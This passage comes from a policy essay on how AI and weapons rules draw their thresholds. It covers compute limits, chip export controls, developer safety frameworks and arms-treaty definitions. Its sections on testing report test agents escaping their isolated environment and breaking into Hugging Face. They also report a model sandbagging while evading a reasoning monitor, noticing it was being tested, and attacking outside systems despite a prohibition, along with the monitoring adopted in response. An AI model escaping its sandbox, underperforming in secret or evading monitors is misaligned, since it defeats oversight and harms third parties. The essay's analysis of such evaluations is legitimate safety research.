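Legislators can include distilled models in the definition. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. But that threshold is probably far too high to cover a distillation like DeepSeek's, which would have cost thousands of dollars by the estimate above.

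### Splitting the work

A developer can split a training run across several sites, which makes it harder to notice. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/600 of the compute used for Llama 3.1, so the method was still far from the scale of the largest runs.

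Distributed training is a more serious problem for a low compute limit. Twenty separate clusters of 16 H100s could together reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks, if communication between them caused no delay. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together on a task as one cluster, wherever they are. To make distributed training harder, it also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. Enforcing the first rule would require detecting that the twenty clusters were working together.

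A company could also split the model itself into ten specialist models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and add a program that sends each question to the relevant specialist. Each model would be just under the EU threshold, although together they would have used nine times that amount. This would be a form of building to the limit, but there is little sign that anyone has done it to avoid regulation. Specialists trained separately may be less capable than a single large model.

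### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds are usually defended as a first filter, which doesn't have to measure danger accurately. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should use tests and other evidence to decide what safeguards each one needs. Such a filter spares the great majority of developers this scrutiny, because they never train anything near 10^25 FLOP. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, replied to this kind of proposal the same year, arguing that the link between compute and risk was so weak and changeable that the existing thresholds were likely to fail.

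Heim and Koessler's defence works better for the EU's law than for California's or New York's. Under the EU's law, a developer can contest the classification of a harmless model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below that level. California and New York have no comparable way to cover a model below their thresholds. But a fixed threshold becomes a less selective filter as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, little more than two years after the first.

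The defence doesn't apply to the MIRI draft, which normally makes training runs above 10^24 FLOP illegal, whatever the model can do. The draft accepts that this will forbid some harmless models, because nobody knows what amount of compute is dangerous and setting the ceiling too high could be catastrophic. That argument depends heavily on the draft's view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. A government that considered the danger remote would have little reason to accept such a low ceiling.

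### Chips built to the limit

Training compute depends on chips, which are easier to control than software because they are physical and few companies can make them. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it passed both a threshold for processing power and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The data rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

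Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second. It then reduced the newer H100's rate from 900 to 400 and called the result the H800, which was also legal. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and wrote software that partly made up for the slower connections.

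In October 2023 the bureau dropped the threshold for connections and relied on two other measures. The first was total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps that a chip can do in a second, in trillions. The 2 counts each step as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Faster arithmetic on shorter numbers therefore doesn't automatically raise the score. For 16-bit numbers, the two chips that matter most here come out as follows:

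- H100: 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824
- H20: 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

The second measure was performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold several small chips, each below the TPP limit, for customers to combine. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4.

A data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Chips below those thresholds fell into a middle tier if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of middle-tier chips could often notify the bureau instead of applying for a licence.

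These rules stopped sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just over 1 per cent below the threshold for the middle tier. It appears to be an H100 with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled, so the chip's area stayed the same and its density fell to about 2.9, also just under the density threshold. Nvidia made a similar change to its RTX 4090 gaming card to produce a Chinese version, the 4090D. Its TPP is about 4,700, just below the 4,800 at which a gaming card needed a licence.

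The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had faster memory than the H100, and the rule put no limit on memory.

| Chip | TPP | Data exchange with other chips, GB/s | Memory speed, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

A chip running a large language model has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training but very good at producing answers. It became more valuable once models such as o1 and R1 improved their results by generating long chains of reasoning. The bureau had set its threshold when training seemed to be the main concern, and the chip Nvidia built to comply with it was well suited to the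 reasoning models that followed.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds. The government reversed the decision in July. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

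### Countries in three tiers

Controls on sales to China encouraged companies to buy chips elsewhere. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies would have been able to buy chips almost freely. Most other countries would each have had a basic quota of about 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to some 50,000 H100s. The rule would have blocked sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. It would also have required licences to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

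The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The quota put countries in the middle tier below their neighbours, so they had little reason to welcome it. The government promised a replacement, which took a year and a half.

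Meanwhile, much of the demand moved to Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. A Chinese company could not legally buy the best chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in a data centre abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

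This large-scale displacement defeated much of the purpose of the controls, because a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is just as capable as one trained in Shanghai. The United States kept some influence, since it could later cut off a foreign data centre but not chips inside China.

### Limits on renting

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally abolishes the three tiers and requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

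The main new rule limits renting. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is the processing power of about 758 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their calculations, 758 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^25 in about five months. The limit rules out renting enough chips at one site to train the largest models quickly, but still allows substantial work.

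The rule covers several ways of getting around it. It counts data centres that share work over a network together, according to Morrison Foerster. Chips already installed abroad can also become subject to a licence if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sellers must ask about a data centre's customers and who owns them, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

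Some gaps remain. A Chinese developer could apparently rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, though training a single large model that way would be hard. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. Companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, need many chips for recommendations and also train language models, so a data centre may struggle to check which purpose a customer is using its chips for.

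The bureau says renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when it restricted exports "for an entity" based in China. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. WilmerHale notes that the bureau previously supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

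### The H200 and the line around it

While restricting chip rentals, the United States had relaxed its limits on selling chips directly to China. President Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20, and its memory is faster than that of either chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Applications for faster chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, still face a presumption of refusal. The bureau names AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, as another chip that qualifies. The government therefore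 seems to have set the TPP limit just above products it had already decided to allow.

The January rule makes it harder to design chips that fall just within the limit. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit. Applicants also have to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. This cap matters because limiting the speed of each chip doesn't stop a buyer from using more of them.

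Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the bans had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, and officials hoped that access to the H200 would slow this down. Democratic senators objected that the chips could help China's armed forces and its cyberattacks. Their objection is hard to dismiss because the H200 is at least as good for training as the chips that the 2022 rule had banned.

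China restricted imports of the H200 to protect its own chipmakers, and in November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That is twelve times the basic quota that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have given a country in its middle tier. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. The American policy of case-by-case review remains in place.

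### Smuggling

Chinese buyers also obtain banned chips illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Many were Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could buy legally.

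In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The prosecutors said that people in the wider network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, then described the goods falsely on shipping documents. Inspectors could have discovered the relabelling by opening the boxes. The January 2026 rule made some H200 sales legal, so Chinese companies now have less reason to smuggle that chip, but they still have an incentive to smuggle faster ones.

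## Limits set by what a model can do in tests

Regulators or developers can test a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and use the result, rather than a proxy such as compute, to decide which rules apply. A model that does well enough goes into the upper tier however little compute its developer used, so distillation and better algorithms no longer keep dangerous models in a lower tier. But tests come only after training, and poor ones can put a model in the wrong tier. So far, developers have mostly set such limits for themselves, in voluntary policies.

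### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a domain only if AI could plausibly cause severe harm there, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers must also be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to repair. The three tracked domains are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

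For each domain, OpenAI describes a threat and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, the High threat is a terrorist using a known pathogen. A model reaches High if it gives meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to a "novice", defined as someone with basic technical training. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a biological threat using laboratory equipment without human help.

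Most of the tests below have a pass mark taken from the scores of human experts. The figures are percentages for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model when it was released in September 2026. They come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model.

| Test for High in biology | Pass mark | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
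| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra passed three of the four tests by that method and would have passed two without it. None of the tests shows whether a novice could grow a pathogen, so they too are proxies for the danger, though much more direct ones than a count of FLOP. OpenAI says laboratory studies might still change its conclusion.

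The last step sets safeguards for each tier. A model rated High must be protected against theft and, before it is released, against misuse. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

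Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets similar thresholds for biology and chemistry. CB-1 covers models that significantly help people who have basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that help stronger groups, such as a funded team with expert advice, make new weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" and sets an alert below each one to give itself time to prepare. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, but Google judged that the model had not reached the level itself. Google also added a level for harmful manipulation that year, a few months after OpenAI had dropped its persuasion category.

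### High in February, Critical in September

These policies faced their hardest test in 2026, in cybersecurity. Models had been improving quickly. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on one set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The threshold covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass all three of the company's tests: professional hacking problems, flawed web applications and a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not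 sufficient for High, partly because the simulated network had no defenders. It treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote without this qualification that the model "hits 'high'".

The margin may have been small. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it did not perform consistently enough. On the web application challenges, which OpenAI used to test consistency, the new model succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the old one 87 per cent. With three attempts at each of the 34 challenges, that is a difference of about three attempts, though results on the simulated network also counted.

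The evidence on Astra was much stronger. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and confirmed on 1 September that it had.

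OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system and told it to break into them, but offered no ideas for how to do it. Astra built a working attack on a version of the browser after 29 hours. When the experts noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections, they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

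Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system also do not obviously count as "many" systems, so OpenAI's classification involved some judgement. Caution seems reasonable, because underrating a model could leave a dangerous one with weak safeguards, while overrating it mostly costs money.

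### Different permissions for different users

OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, but restricted what most customers could do with it. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration attack on a software flaw. With the permissions of Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers, the same model completed 92 per cent. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission against their own systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue later.

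Anthropic offers one model to different customers under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. In their joint system card of June 2026, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the CB-2 threshold. That threshold concerns novel weapons, so a model can give such attackers dangerous help without reaching it.

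These tiers classify users more than models. They let defenders use abilities that would be dangerous if generally available, whereas a ban on the model would block defenders too. But changing an account may be enough to turn the restricted version into the permissive one. OpenAI's threat analysis includes stolen accounts and users who split an attack into steps that look harmless individually. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI therefore adds monitoring and bans some accounts.

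### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running many copies of an unreleased model as agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

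METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the exercise would score them.

The isolation was too weak for the abilities being tested, and the monitoring was inadequate. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on models in internal use and on its largest training runs, so it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable and isolated risky work more thoroughly from the internet.

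OpenAI's framework warned that a model with High cyber ability might get past the company's own barriers, but it required protection against a misbehaving model only for "large-scale internal deployment", not for tests. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but those safeguards also hide what a model can do, so the framework tells testers to use a version that almost never refuses. Measuring a dangerous ability properly therefore requires running the model in its most dangerous form before anyone knows which tier it belongs to.

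OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delaying its largest planned run until 28 August. For models at Sol's level or above, it also began monitoring all tests and reinforcement learning with tools. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff can't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

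### Scores that depend on the tester

A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks it. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since better tools, more training or more time might reveal more ability. In the browser attack, for example, a tester who had stopped after a day and a half would have recorded no success against the official release. Outside evaluators often have to stop early, and Apollo Research had three days to check Astra for deception.

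Tests can also become less informative over time. By September OpenAI had retired the hacking and web-application exercises it had used to identify High models, because the newest models solved nearly all of them. Astra scored 100 per cent on another benchmark, in which models must exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, and in one exercise Astra attacked through a different flaw that it had memorised. The company built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

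OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for the Critical tier in biology and set preliminary pass marks for the new ones after internal discussions and a survey of 14 experts. In one of the new tests, models predict how well coronaviruses enter cells. Astra's best version scored 0.45, well below the pass mark of 0.75, but OpenAI admits that choosing the mark was difficult. Developers who write a test and set its pass mark at about the same time have a lot of freedom over which tier their model ends up in.

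Another problem is that models sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company and read the models' written reasoning. Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those cases, it still found about 57 per cent fewer serious problems with Astra than with Sol. This suggests that suspicion of a test doesn't explain the improvement, although the check would miss any suspicion the models didn't write down.

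A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a program that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following testers' instructions, so the experiment is evidence that it can do this, not that it tends to. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. Such a model could stay in a lower tier than the one it belongs in.

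Two tests of the same tendency can also give different results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether models would attack decoy systems placed next to a very hard exercise. Sol tried in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, designed its own simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the rules explicitly prohibited internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500. AISI isn't sure how much to infer from this, because Astra often identified the environment as a possible simulation. OpenAI later added a warning to its report that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

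### Models that anyone can download

Giving different users different permissions works only while the developer controls the model. If the developer publishes the parameters, making the model open-weight, anyone can run a copy without monitoring and train it not to refuse requests. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

If that gap applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, open-weight models would have matched it between June and September 2026, and would match Astra between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because a lag measured on a set of tasks may not hold for attacks on hardened software. But it suggests that restricting access to the best models delays wider access to similar capabilities by only months.

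Those months could be valuable if defenders use them well. Astra can find flaws in a browser, and the browser's maker can repair them before attackers have a similar model. Hospitals and factories that rarely update their software will benefit much less.

Open-weight models can also weaken the rules for closed ones. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the other developer. This reasoning is partly sound, because refusing a request achieves little if the user can get the same help elsewhere. But it allows OpenAI's safeguards to fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

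### Promises that developers can rewrite

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4.

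Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to careless ones. The new version also adds some accountability. AiNews reports that it requires risk reports every three to six months and, under certain conditions, reviews by outside experts. In it, Anthropic also separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and acknowledges growing uncertainty about how to measure thresholds, particularly in biology.

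A promise to pause only with a significant lead is weak because competitors are rarely far behind. It would have little effect in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The naval treaty of 1936 also let its parties relax their limits when a rival refused to join, but they had to agree on that clause beforehand, whereas Anthropic can change its policy without any other company's consent.

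OpenAI slowed down for Astra, but on terms it set itself. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still working on the revision on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said that Astra might have reached that level. Meanwhile, it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls and continued the rest. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, so the company could end the halt by deciding what was suitable. It released Astra 27 days after the first warning. The safeguards were expensive and seem to have been serious, but nobody outside OpenAI had the power to reject them.

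### Can cyber skill be separated from coding skill?

OpenAI's framework can put one model in several tiers at once. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in speeding up AI research. Separate tiers work for assigning safeguards, but it would be hard to build a model that is excellent at programming and poor at hacking. OpenAI noticed Astra's gains in both at the same time. A programmer who repairs a flaw and an attacker who exploits it both have to find it first, and often have to understand exactly how it makes the software fail.

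Developers therefore try to separate requests instead of skills. The standard version of Astra should help with ordinary programming and refuse to write attacks. Some mistakes are inevitable, because a defender's request to test whether a flaw is dangerous looks much like a thief's. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

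Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to separate, because much of it is specialised and a model can do most jobs without it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The removal had little effect on the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and the models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. That is especially useful for open-weight models, whose developers cannot rely on monitoring. But the models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in their input, and it is unclear how well the method would work on models large enough to work out what they were never taught.

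### Allowing narrow AI and restricting general AI

Some proposals restrict the combination of abilities that would make an AI system hard to control, rather than individual domains. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asks governments to consider three properties. These are autonomy (carrying out long tasks without much supervision), generality (doing many kinds of work, including work the system was not trained for), and intelligence (performing as well as human experts). Aguirre wants societies to keep building systems that have one or two of these properties, but not all three.

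| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Independent audits and an approved case that the risk is low |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | A stricter case, with guarantees such as a reliable way to shut the system down |
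| 4 | Above a fixed limit on computing power | Banned unless states agree to raise the limit | Banned unless states agree to raise the limit |

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert at one thing and would be in tier 1. GPT-4 would also be in tier 1, since Aguirre counts it as general but neither autonomous nor expert. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different combination, a "Scientist AI" that would be general and highly intelligent but would only explain and predict, without pursuing goals of its own.

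One objection is that autonomy is easy to add. Engineers can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by giving it tools and a program that keeps asking it for the next step. Aguirre's definition accounts for this by including systems that someone could easily make autonomous, but it then covers most capable general models, including ones already on sale. Astra worked on the browser attack for more than a day, with up to 64 subordinate agents and no expert guidance, and it would be hard to argue that it belongs below tier 3. When Aguirre published his essay, governments could still have set this limit before the industry reached it. By late 2026 they would have had to withdraw products from paying customers or approve them retrospectively.

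Critics can also say that narrow systems can be dangerous. A program that only designed pathogens would have just one of the three properties. Aguirre answers that regulators could still impose requirements on a tier 1 system based on its risk and use. His scheme is mainly meant to keep AI under human control. A program that designs pathogens but can't act on its own poses a different problem, which biological safeguards address more directly.

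Companies would also have an incentive to relabel general systems as narrow ones. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6-Cyber for specialised security work, but it built the model on the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator would have to test what else such a model can do instead of relying on its advertised purpose. AlphaFold is much easier to classify because it can't write an email or plan a journey.

The economic objection is probably the most serious. Customers want one system that can do a whole job, and a company that sells only narrow tools may lose them to one that sells general agents. Aguirre would counter this by making developers strictly liable, without proof of negligence, for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Liability could make general agents expensive enough for companies to prefer narrower ones, but only in countries whose courts enforce it. Companies could also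 connect many narrow programs to do the work of a general agent. The engineer Eric Drexler described an economy of such services in 2019 and considered it safer than a single general agent, because people could inspect and replace each part. Regulators would still have to decide when a collection of tier 1 programs counts as a tier 3 system.

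## Treaties that ban some types of a weapon and exempt others

Treaty drafters also have to decide what belongs in which class. Four treaties in force ban or restrict one type of weapon and leave closely related types legal, so what they cover depends largely on how the drafters worded the definitions. Two of the four are protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

| Treaty | Key words | What the line depends on | Left outside |
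|---|---|---|---|
| CCW Protocol III, 1980 | "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons" | Purpose | Smoke, signal and illuminating rounds |
| CCW Protocol IV, 1995 | "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness | Purpose | Dazzlers, rangefinders |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" | Type of target | Anti-vehicle mines, mines that a soldier sets off by remote command |
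| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | "explosive submunitions each weighing less than 20 kilograms" | Design features | Munitions with a few submunitions that find their own targets |

### Incendiary weapons and white phosphorus

Protocol III limits the use of incendiary weapons near civilians but lets armies use them against enemy soldiers in the field. Aircraft may not drop incendiary weapons on a military target inside a town or any other concentration of civilians. Ground forces may fire incendiary shells or rockets at the same target if it is "clearly separated" from the civilians and the forces take all feasible precautions.

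The drafters had recently seen American aircraft drop napalm in Vietnam, which probably explains the stricter rule for aircraft. *Incendiary Weapons*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, calls the distinction arbitrary because the burns are just as bad whether the weapon is dropped from the air or launched from the ground. The distinction also fits current weapons poorly. The looser rule applies to a Russian Grad launcher that can fire 40 incendiary rockets in about 20 seconds, each carrying 180 burning capsules, while the stricter rule applies to a small drone that drops one incendiary charge.

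The larger gap concerns white phosphorus, which ignites in air and gives off thick white smoke. Armies use it to hide troops or light up a battlefield. It can burn a person to the bone, and particles left in a wound can reignite when a doctor removes the bandage. But Human Rights Watch's *White Phosphorus* (2026) explains that Protocol III does not cover white phosphorus munitions, because they were designed mainly to produce smoke or light. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't cover them either, because armies use them to burn and not to poison.

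The definition depends on what a weapon was designed to do, regardless of how the gunner uses it. In Fallujah in 2004, American artillery crews fired white phosphorus to drive insurgents out of trenches, then killed them with high explosive. Some of the Americans described the method the next year in *Field Artillery*, a US Army magazine. The United States had not yet joined Protocol III, but the protocol would not have covered the shells anyway.

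Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic verified 23 cases in which Israeli forces used white phosphorus in southern Lebanon between March and May 2026. Twenty-two of them involved 33 munitions in total, according to Shafaq News' *HRW* (2026). A common type of white phosphorus artillery shell scatters 116 pieces of burning felt when it bursts in the air. Human Rights Watch considers such airbursts over populated areas indiscriminate and therefore already illegal under international humanitarian law. Israel has said it uses the shells to make smoke. Israel has never joined Protocol III, so a better definition in the protocol would not have bound it.

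Human Rights Watch (2011) proposed widening the definition to cover all incendiary munitions. Under a definition based on effect, a shell that burns people would count as incendiary whatever its designers intended. Protocol I of the CCW already uses this kind of definition, banning weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with fragments that X-rays can't detect.

Defining incendiary weapons by their burning effect is difficult because most explosives can start fires. A definition that covered every munition with some burning effect would include ordinary bombs and tracer bullets, so drafters would still have to decide how much burning effect is enough to count. The problem seems manageable for Protocol III, because it restricts where incendiary weapons can be used and doesn't ban them. An army could still lay a phosphorus smokescreen in open country, and smoke shells without phosphorus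 exist for use in towns.

The politics are harder because the CCW works by consensus. *Challenging incendiary weapons*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, says that Russia and Cuba have refused even to put Protocol III on the agenda. Between 2021 and 2025, at least 27 parties asked for dedicated talks. According to Anadolu's *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law* (2026), a few countries opposed the idea again at the November 2026 review conference, which rejected it.

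### Cluster munitions that look for a target

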